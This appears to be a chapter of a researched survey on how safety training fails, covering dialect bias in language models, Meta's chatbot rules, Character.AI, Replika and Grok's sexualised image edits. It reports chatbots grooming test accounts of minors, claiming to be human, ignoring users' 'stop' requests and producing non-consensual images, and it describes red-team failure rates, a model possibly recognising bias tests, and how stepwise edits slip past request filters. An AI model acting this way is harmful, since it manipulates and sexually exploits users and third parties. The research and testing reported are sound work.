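*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026), the largest recent test, found that models still show racial bias in response to dialect. It put yes-or-no questions to 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026. All 19 were less likely to call a text professional, or its writer educated or hireable, when the text was in African American English. The average gap for hireability was 30 percentage points, and the gap was statistically significant in 14 models. Sixteen models also rated the writers as less intelligent.

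Names had the opposite effect, with all 19 models rating people with distinctively Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found a similar reversal using 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5 recommended candidates with white-sounding names for a phone interview 2.12 points more often, but nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap.

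Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. It slightly favoured Black names in Gao and colleagues' study but rated writers of African American English as less hireable in Törnberg's. An employer who checked the model only by swapping names would conclude it was not biased against Black applicants.

Biased word associations have also persisted, although some models now largely avoid them when they write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' test on 15 stereotypes.

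| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning had no such effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "cause" and bad events. This suggests that the extra steps lead GPT and Claude to apply values about fairness that they learned in training. These models may also just have become better at recognising a bias test, and Apsel and Jones acknowledge that the bias could still show up elsewhere. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) reports that models also differ in whether they show biased associations at all.

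Oldenhof and colleagues studied Straattaal, a Dutch street language that mixes in words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and English. Models linked it with people from migrant backgrounds, and larger and newer models did so more strongly. Straattaal did emerge among migrant communities, so the link is partly accurate and is weaker evidence of prejudice than a lower rating for intelligence.

The newest models in Törnberg's test came out in 2025, and by then the bias had persisted through several generations of safety training. His results don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would judge the same texts.

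### Why training can leave the association in place

Preference training scores one reply to one prompt at a time. A slur is visible in a single reply, so raters mark it down and the reward model learns to do the same. Hidden bias appears only when replies to different prompts are compared. Suppose a model recommends interviews for 60 of 100 applicants who write in standard English, but 50 of 100 equally qualified applicants who write in African American English. Each rejection may be polite and plausible, so a rater who reads them one by one sees nothing to penalise.

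Developers could add such comparisons, but Hofmann and colleagues found no examples in common feedback datasets that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. They argue that developers look for open racism because it is well known, while few think to check for dialect prejudice. Törnberg similarly argues that developers have a strong reason to fix the gap between names, because anyone can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" and compare the results. The timing of the reversal fits this explanation, although neither he nor Gao and colleagues could inspect the companies' training.

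Some training steps may add to the bias. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English and matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on it. Research summarised in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that filters meant to remove toxic or low-quality text also discard a disproportionate amount of the dialect, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. Some online text in the dialect is parody that mocks Black speakers.

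In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after its alignment training. Agreement with openly racist statements fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but on word associations, the share linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 50%. In a smaller Llama model, after alignment training, the internal activity for "black" and "white" resembled colours more than races when the prompt was ambiguous. The researchers hypothesise that the safeguards don't activate in these cases because the model doesn't treat the words as referring to race. When they inserted internal activity from a prompt that was clearly about race, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

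The same result may be less worrying if the model treats "black" as a colour, because its answers may then partly reflect old colour symbolism, as in "a black day", rather than associations with Black people. Consistent with this, the aligned 70B model's score dropped to 38.5% when the researchers used racially distinctive names. This ambiguity weakens the word-association evidence, including Bai and colleagues' most striking example, but doesn't affect the dialect experiments.

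Training on matched pairs has so far partly reduced this bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced bias on several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated tweets separately. It did not consistently reduce bias when the model saw both versions together, the setting where the researchers had found the most bias before this training.

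### How far the tests apply to ordinary use

Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, such as having a chatbot decide on a death sentence based on a tweet, are artificial. They left out other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect, and the effect might be much smaller with a full case file. Research on hiring shows how much the set-up matters. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that disagree even on which group the models favour. In its own test of five older models, the differences by race were less consistent than those by gender.

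Forced choices are another weakness of these tests. Bai and colleagues' word test offers two labels and no "neither" option, and Törnberg's questions allow only yes or no. He excluded refusals, which were common for the Gemini models. In ordinary conversation, a chatbot could decline or qualify its answer. But an employer who uses a model to screen applications wants a yes or no.

Törnberg's dialect test also used only 35 pairs of texts, which he built by applying features of the dialect systematically. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of such features produces stronger stereotypes, so his texts may overstate the effect of ordinary writing in the dialect. The lower ratings for intelligence are much harder to defend than the gap for professional tone, which was the largest but also the easiest to excuse. Many people would call "ain't" unprofessional in a job application without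 thinking less of the writer.

The bias is more likely to matter in content moderation, where models read informal text, than in ordinary chatbot use or hiring. Most people don't ask chatbots to judge strangers, and most applicants write their résumés in standard English. Eighteen of the 19 models Törnberg tested were more likely to call a message toxic when it was in African American English, by 9 percentage points on average. A company that used one of these models as an output filter could block harmless messages because of their dialect.

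## Sexual role-play on Meta AI, Character.AI and Replika

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gave written permission for some of the chatbot output that most shocked the public, whereas no developer is known to have told its model to judge people who write in African American English less favorably. Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Reuters described the document in August 2025, in a report that Global News also ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

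### What Meta allowed

Meta's standards allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to compliment a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people for a protected characteristic. This exception allowed Meta AI to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

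According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Some were detailed enough to deal separately with three differently worded requests for sexualised pictures of Taylor Swift, and suggested answering one with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Given that detail, it's hard to believe that the passages on children were a mistake nobody noticed.

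Meta deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and said Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He also said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged. Meta declined to comment on the race example or share the updated document, so it may still permit racist arguments.

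This case provides little evidence about whether training works. A contractor who followed the standards would have accepted a romantic reply to a child, so there is no reason to expect that training on such judgements would have made those replies rarer.

Stone's defence makes Meta's control of its chatbots look worse, because he admitted that Meta had enforced its ban inconsistently. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. If the ban was the real rule, those chatbots were breaking it. Meta could help show whether the old permission was the main cause of the role-play by publishing how often its chatbots accepted romantic role-play from teenagers' accounts before and after it changed the standards. A sharp fall once contractors had the new rules would suggest that it was.

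### Meta's tests and court cases

More evidence came out in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who accused Meta of failing to stop sexual material and propositions from reaching children. According to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, internal documents in the case indicate that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved minors' access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. If so, Meta knew of the risk when it gave minors access, though it may not have wanted the sexual interactions.

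The clearest evidence of a control problem at Meta is an internal red-teaming test from June 2025, in which testers deliberately tried to make a chatbot misbehave. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, testified that the chatbot failed 66.8% of the time in scenarios involving child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of the time in those involving suicide and self-harm. Even allowing for testers who were trying to cause failures, its safety training was evidently weak or unfinished. Meta said it halted the product's release because of the results. If so, the company failed to train the model properly but caught the problem before release.

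The New Mexico jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, and returned a $375 million verdict. A judge later added $567 million and ordered measures to protect young users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. By August 2026, Meta had lost two cases that year over harm to children and teenagers and was appealing both, according to *In Meta's trial, families of social media victims see a pivotal moment* (Huamani, 2026). Another trial, brought by four states, was then starting. These cases are mostly about the design of social media, so the large sums are poor evidence about chatbots.

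In a letter, Senator Markey's office again urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

### Character.AI and the Setzer case

Character.AI lets users invent characters and publish them for others to talk to. By 2025 it had more than 28 million monthly users and 18 million characters. Its written policies were stricter than Meta's and barred sexual content and grooming, meaning the manipulation of a child towards sexual abuse.

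Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its two founders. In January 2026 both companies agreed in principle to settle her suit and several others, which included claims of negligence, wrongful death and product liability. The filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

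In a joint statement quoted by ABC 17 News, the parties praised Character.AI's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it also meant that no jury decided what part the chatbot had played in Setzer's death, and no trial revealed how Character.AI had trained its model or how often its filters failed.

The best public evidence on that comes from testers. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, working with another group, the Heat Initiative, describes about 50 hours of conversation with 50 characters. Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15. They registered the accounts as belonging to minors and told each character the child's age within the first five minutes. They chose characters that had at least 5,000 previous interactions and would appeal to the child, and talked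 to each for 15 minutes. They then held longer conversations, of 30 to 60 minutes, with the 26 characters that contributed ideas of their own.

The researchers counted 669 harmful replies. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, about one every ten minutes. Another 173 involved emotional manipulation, such as a character claiming to be human or to feel abandoned when the child was away. The researchers also counted 44 cases of racism and hate speech.

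These numbers don't measure the rate for a typical teenager. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, they dropped the less responsive characters, and a single long conversation could add many replies to the total. They didn't report the total number of replies, including harmless ones, or test another company's chatbot the same way. Still, testers who had twice said they were children should not have received even a tenth as many sexual replies.

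On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced changes to stop sexual dialogue with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In December 2024 it announced limits on what teenagers could write and how characters could reply. ParentsTogether Action ran its test months later. Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* reports the company's response that the testers' accounts should have triggered its extra protections for minors. Either those protections or the system for applying them failed. The Washington Post found that the filters blocked some risky exchanges and let others through.

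Role-play probably makes this kind of failure more likely. Character.AI users want characters that stay in role, and the character's description is part of the model's context. If a user has described a flirtatious adult, the model has to depart from that description as soon as a child appears. A general-purpose assistant has no such description to depart from. Character.AI also had little chance to catch bad descriptions before other users could chat with the characters. When the researchers published their own character, it became available immediately, apparently without any safety review.

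### Is an age limit control of the model?

In October 2025 Character.AI stopped trying to make open-ended chat safe for minors. Nolan (2025) reported that the company would end such chats for users under 18 by 25 November, after limiting them to two hours a day and then to less. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. The company identified users under 18 by combining its own model with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

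An age limit controls access to the model and leaves the model's behaviour as it was. It can still protect a lot of children, but how many depends on the age check. Before the change, Character.AI gave users it recognised as minors a stricter version of its technology, while minors who posed as adults got the ordinary version. The average number of sexual replies per hour of minors' chat was therefore

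$$R = d\,r_T + (1-d)\,r_A$$

Here $d$ is the share of minors' chat time on accounts the company recognises as minors', $r_T$ is the number of sexual replies per hour in the teenage version, and $r_A$ is the number per hour in the adult version. Ending open-ended chat for recognised minors removes the first term but does not change the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teenage version gives two sexual replies an hour and the adult version gives five. If the company recognises 90% of minors, an age limit that shuts them out cuts the average for all minors from 2.3 to 0.5, a fall of 78%. If it recognises only half, the average falls from 3.5 to 2.5, or 29%. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that nobody who loses access comes back with a false age. A model that gave fewer sexual replies would also help the minors the check misses and adults who don't want such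 replies.

The age check is therefore the weak point. As of August 2025, Character.AI did not verify ages. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for children, had found it easy to get past the age gates on companion apps and Character.AI's protections for teenagers, according to its *AI Companions Decoded*. Child safety advocates welcomed the new limit when Character.AI announced it, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

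Character.AI may have set its age limit because of legal risk, because it couldn't control its model, or both. The company tried restricting the content for a year before removing the chats, which is consistent with a failure of control. But it was also facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators, and might well have barred minors even if its filters worked nearly all the time.

An owner can also reverse an age limit much faster than it can retrain a model. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could undo them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The platform then had more than 21 million American accounts,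 including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026).

On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winning bidder for the platform and its AI models, with a bid of just over $32 million. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 and has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court plans to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

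### Replika's unwanted advances

Adults can also receive unwanted sexual messages. Luka has offered Replika as an AI friend since 2017 and has advertised it as "a companion who cares". In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) studied complaints about Replika in Google Play reviews.

The study began with 154,315 English-language reviews from September 2017 to October 2023. Dropping very short and very long reviews and keeping only negative ones left 35,105. GPT-3.5 identified 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human annotators checked them and rejected 240, leaving 800. The table shows what these reviewers complained about. One review can count under several headings.

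| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent sexual behaviour | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Failed controls, such as "stop" or relationship settings | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Uncomfortable role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

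Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of the reviews collected, but this isn't the share of users who received unwanted advances. Most people never write a review, and those who do are often angry. On the other hand, humans checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged, so the study missed any complaints the model overlooked. It also left out the longest reviews, which may have contained the most detailed accounts. The researchers couldn't see the conversations. Some reviewers believed that Luka's employees were watching them through their cameras, which the researchers attribute to false claims by the chatbot.

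Replika's failure to reliably follow users' relationship settings is the clearest sign of a technical problem. Users could choose a relationship such as friend, mentor or sibling, and some paid Luka, the developer, for the choice. One reviewer picked "brother" to avoid sexual advances and got them anyway.

The subscription offers look much more like a business decision, because a model can write a flirtatious message by mistake, but people have to build a payment screen. Reviewers said the chatbot sent a blurred sexual image unprompted, followed by an offer to unlock it with a paid plan. Luka's advertisements in 2024 also promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies.

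Training may have added to both problems. According to Luka's chief executive, from August 2021 Replika ran on Luka's own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fine-tuned using user feedback. If, hypothetically, 60% of the users who vote like an advance and 40% dislike it, a reward model trained on all the votes together will score advances as good on average, and training will make them more common for everybody, including users who chose "brother" as their relationship. Luka could avoid this by training the reward model to take each user's chosen relationship into account. Namvarpour and colleagues raise a similar worry, citing research that Replika's main users are young men.

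This is the general danger of training for engagement, meaning whatever keeps people chatting or paying. Users who hate the advances leave and stop voting, so over time the feedback comes mostly from people who want more. The Replika study can't prove that this happened, because it has no data on individual votes or how Luka used them.

The timing of complaints points more strongly to product features. Complaints rose around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began to send selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of monthly reviews that December, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars. Early in 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data and Luka restricted erotic role-play, after which complaints fell significantly. Press coverage may have affected what reviewers wrote about, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one change. But Luka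 seems to have been able to greatly reduce the advances once it decided to, though the restriction upset users who valued the erotic role-play.

### OpenAI's adult mode and the rules for companions

In late 2025, OpenAI reaffirmed that it would let adults generate erotic material with ChatGPT before the end of the year. After repeated delays, this "adult mode" still had no launch date in September 2026 and the existing restrictions still applied, according to a Brazilian newspaper column, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

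The plan depends on telling adults from children. In August 2026, OpenAI began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a separate teen version of ChatGPT without romantic language or implied feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). By October, Common Sense Media had found that the promised protections weren't working as described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

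Adult mode would also lower the failure rate in OpenAI's monitoring figures, even if the model wrote exactly the same replies. If OpenAI allowed erotica for adults, some replies that now count as breaking its rules on sexual content would comply with them.

At least two American states have laws in force that specifically cover companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a procedure on suicide. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual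 conduct.

The California law's extra duties apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, so they don't protect a child who passes as an adult. Its provision on sexual content doesn't clearly cover the kind of written romantic role-play that Meta's standards allowed. Neither state's law requires companies to keep minors out, so Character.AI's age limit went further than either law requires.

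## Grok's sexualised images of real people

Grok's image editor affected people who may never have used Grok, whereas the sexual role-play on Character.AI and Replika involved people who had chosen to talk to a chatbot. On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. A user could tag Grok under somebody else's photo and describe a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same public thread. Within days, users were asking it to undress women and children.

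Researchers call the results non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, meaning AI-made sexualised pictures of a real person who did not agree to them. X says it has "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, but Virginia and Oregon now argue in court that the company allowed these pictures in practice.

### From launch to restrictions

Use of Grok's image editor rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in swimwear. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between then and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

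On 9 January (8 January in the Times's account), X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. But a paywall, like Character.AI's age limit, doesn't change the model. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, cite a criticism from an audit of 43 incidents that the paywall made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

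X went further on 14 January, saying that nobody would be able to use Grok's account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored the kind of request X had named but still fulfilled some similar ones. The change came so quickly that it was probably a filter or new instructions rather than a retrained model. X didn't extend the change to Grok's separate app and website, and the app went on undressing real people in images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

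Reuters also found that Grok made sexualised pictures of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This failure is unusually clear because users had stated the lack of consent, which a model normally cannot determine from a photo.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, also found that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children it had identified were still visible on X a week or more later. Willis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images*, reports that some images X had marked as removed were still available at their own web addresses. X's reporting system had been weak for years. In a 2024 audit described by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported non-consensual nude images to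 X, which removed none of them within three weeks. When the researchers reported images for copyright infringement instead, X removed them promptly.

### Three measurements

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Using AI to help with the sorting, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied the share in the sample to all the images:

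$$\hat{S} = N \times \frac{k}{n} = 4{,}621{,}000 \times \frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

$N$ is the total number of images, $n$ is the size of the sample, $k$ is the number of sexualised images in it and $\hat{S}$ is the estimate for the whole of X. CCDH's exact estimate is 3,002,712, which implies that its unrounded total was about 4.62 million. Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X. CCDH judged that 101 of the sexualised images in the sample probably showed children, and the same calculation gives an estimate of 23,338 such images on X.

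The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the main estimate, which has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way, or 30,000 images. The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on only 101 pictures, and its 95% range is about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in classifying the pictures could matter more than chance. Each picture of a young-looking adult that CCDH classified as showing a child would add 231 to the estimate for children.

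CCDH also used a broad definition. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An invented character in swimwear could meet that definition, as could a user's edited picture of herself. The 3 million figure is an estimate of all sexualised images, so the number of non-consensual ones must be lower.

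Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million, were sexualised pictures of women. CCDH also counted men and children, which, together with the Times's caution, could explain much of the gap between 41% and CCDH's 65%. The Times didn't measure consent either, although it found that the altered pictures included some of actresses, influencers and apparently ordinary users.

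Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower measure, counting only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. They collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had introduced its restrictions. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An open-source model, Qwen3.5, examined the text and pictures in these conversations and flagged 2,643 that seemed to qualify. A human annotator reviewed all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture leaves 1,469, or 2.94%.

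The true rate may well have been higher. Users or X may have deleted some of the images from the 1,436 missing conversations because they were abusive. If all of those conversations had contained abusive images, the rate would be 5.8%. Qwen3.5 could also have missed more cases than the researchers suggest. They checked 200 conversations by hand, including 100 that the model had cleared. Their accuracy figures imply that it missed about one real case among those 100. The same miss rate across all 47,398 conversations it cleared would add about 470 cases and raise the overall rate to 4%. One missed case is far too few for a firm estimate, but even a small error rate across so many conversations could change the result.

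| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 19 February to 27 March |
| Unit | Image | Image | Conversation in which Grok made an image |
| What counted | Sexualised men, women or children | Sexualised women | Explicit request for a sexualised picture of a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
| Number examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 50,041 |
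| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 2.94–3.05% |
| Estimated total | 3 million of 4.6 million | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None |

The difference between the 65% and 3% shares doesn't show that X's restrictions almost solved the problem, mainly because CCDH and Fontana and colleagues used such different definitions. Suppose that 650 of 1,000 images from one day in January showed people in revealing clothing, but that only 250 came from explicit requests to sexualise a real person. CCDH's definition would give 65% and Fontana and colleagues' would give 25% for the same images.

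The denominators also differ. CCDH counted images, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations, so a user who got five sexualised versions of a photo in one thread would add five to the first count and one to the second. The paywall also changed who used the feature, and so what else they made with it. Even a real fall in the share wouldn't prove there were fewer victims, since 3% of a million images (30,000) is more than 65% of 40,000 (26,000).

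The number of sexualised images probably fell a lot in January, because the paywall cut the number of images overall and Grok began to ignore the most popular kind of request. Measuring the fall would require applying one definition to images from before and after the restrictions. CCDH has a sample from January and Fontana and colleagues have published their prompts, so this looks feasible if the January conversations are still available. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell, because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions.

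Their study is better evidence that the repair was incomplete. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day they made up just over 6% of image conversations. Of the 839 users involved, the nine most active produced 20.3% of the confirmed cases, or about 310, all in public, so a company with zero tolerance for such pictures should have been able to find their accounts.

### Making and publishing a picture in one step

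People could make fake nude pictures long before Grok, but according to Fontana and colleagues, it used to take four steps: finding a suitable tool, obtaining and uploading a photo of the target, generating the picture in private, and publishing it somewhere else. On X, a user can do all of this with one public reply, because the photo is often already in the thread and Grok posts the result publicly.

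Making fake pictures easier to produce makes abuse more common, but publishing them as soon as they are made matters at least as much. Someone who makes a fake picture in private may never share it. On X, the user has no chance to reconsider, and the target may find the picture directly beneath her own post, where her followers can see it too. On 5 January, one woman replied to a sexualised picture of herself, demanding that it be deleted immediately and saying she had never given permission.

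A public reply also shows everyone who reads it that the request worked. This probably helped the practice spread quickly, much as publicity in July 2025 attracted people who wanted to provoke more antisemitic posts from Grok.

Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted far more, at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. The comparison overstates the difference in harm, because a video takes more work than a still picture and many of Grok's pictures were less explicit.

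In Fontana and colleagues' data, 80.9% of the targets were women or looked feminine, and 85.9% of the conversations targeted a single person. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, but this figure is uncertain because the model assigned people to the right public role only 52% of the time in a check. The researchers think the figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

xAI controlled the account that published these pictures, so it could have checked each one before posting it, whereas the operator of a private image tool can't control what users do with the pictures afterwards. xAI had said in July 2025 that it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted, which suggests that it already had a step where it could add such a check.

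### Why small edits are hard to filter

Much of the abuse consisted of small edits to clothing, pose, the body or the scene, and 75% of the confirmed conversations combined at least two kinds of edit. Each change can look innocuous by itself. A filter that checks only the wording of a request to alter someone's clothes can't distinguish a normal edit for a fashion shoot from an abusive one that sexualises a stranger.

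A filter that judges requests one at a time also doesn't measure how much a picture has changed from the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter scores how much each edit sexualises a picture and blocks anything above 5. Three successive edits that score 3 each would all pass, although they add up to 9. If the filter compared each result with the original photo, it would block the second edit, which brings the total to 6. Fontana and colleagues don't report how many users edited pictures in steps like this, since a single request can contain several kinds of edit.

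Checking the finished picture helps, but a simple nudity detector will pass a sexualised picture of someone who is still clothed, and no detector can determine whether the person consented. Even the researchers' human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person or was intimate.

Still, the problem looks more manageable than this might suggest. Qwen3.5 wrongly flagged 1,117 conversations, only about one in 43 of those without a confirmed case. The rate was this low because the model's input included the whole exchange, with the pictures before and after the edit. If xAI had run a similar check before Grok posted, it would have caught most of the abuse that the study found, while refusing about the same proportion of the other image conversations. That would annoy some users, but preventing this kind of harm seems worth it.

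A blunter option is to ban any edit that makes a real person's photo more sexual, whoever asks. Only 57 of the 1,526 confirmed requests came from users who presented themselves as the person in the photo, so a ban would block few people with a good claim to have consented. xAI also wouldn't need to check whether a user is the person in the photo.

### Did the company choose weak safeguards?

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026. The defendants include SpaceX because it now owns X and Grok. In its complaint, Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product" and marketed a "spicy mode" for producing nudity. It calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). *Virginia sues SpaceX,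 X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the companies of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards and is seeking up to $2,500 per violation.

In January, 35 state attorneys general had already written to xAI that some of Grok's behaviour was "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. The City of Baltimore brought its own consumer protection case in March with its *Complaint* (2026).

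The companies did not answer the Associated Press's request for comment on the November lawsuits. In January, they blamed users. X's Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, also said that users, not X, were responsible. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records his remark among dozens of official responses, most of them hostile to the company.

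Huge numbers of people got these pictures from Grok by simply asking for them. A company can reasonably plead that users attacked its chatbot when they had to work hard to get round its defences, but Grok's users didn't have to do that. Punishing users afterwards also does little for the person in a picture that thousands of people have already seen.

The states' argument about "spicy mode" is weaker than it sounds, because a company can allow erotic pictures of invented adults while intending to forbid such pictures of real people. The reported complaints contain nothing comparable to Meta's written rules on romantic chats with children.

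The company's slow response is better evidence for the states. In July 2025, xAI switched off Grok's public text replies within a day of the update it blamed for the antisemitic posts. This time X left the editor open to everyone for 11 days and to paying users for another five. Reuters reported the flood of images on 3 January, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. On 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement on the site, though he didn't mention the images. X's eventual restrictions didn't cover the app and website.

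Disorganisation may explain some of this. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents described in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). But a company decides how many people to hire for safety, and Vergnolle agrees with the states that Grok's lack of guardrails was not an accident.

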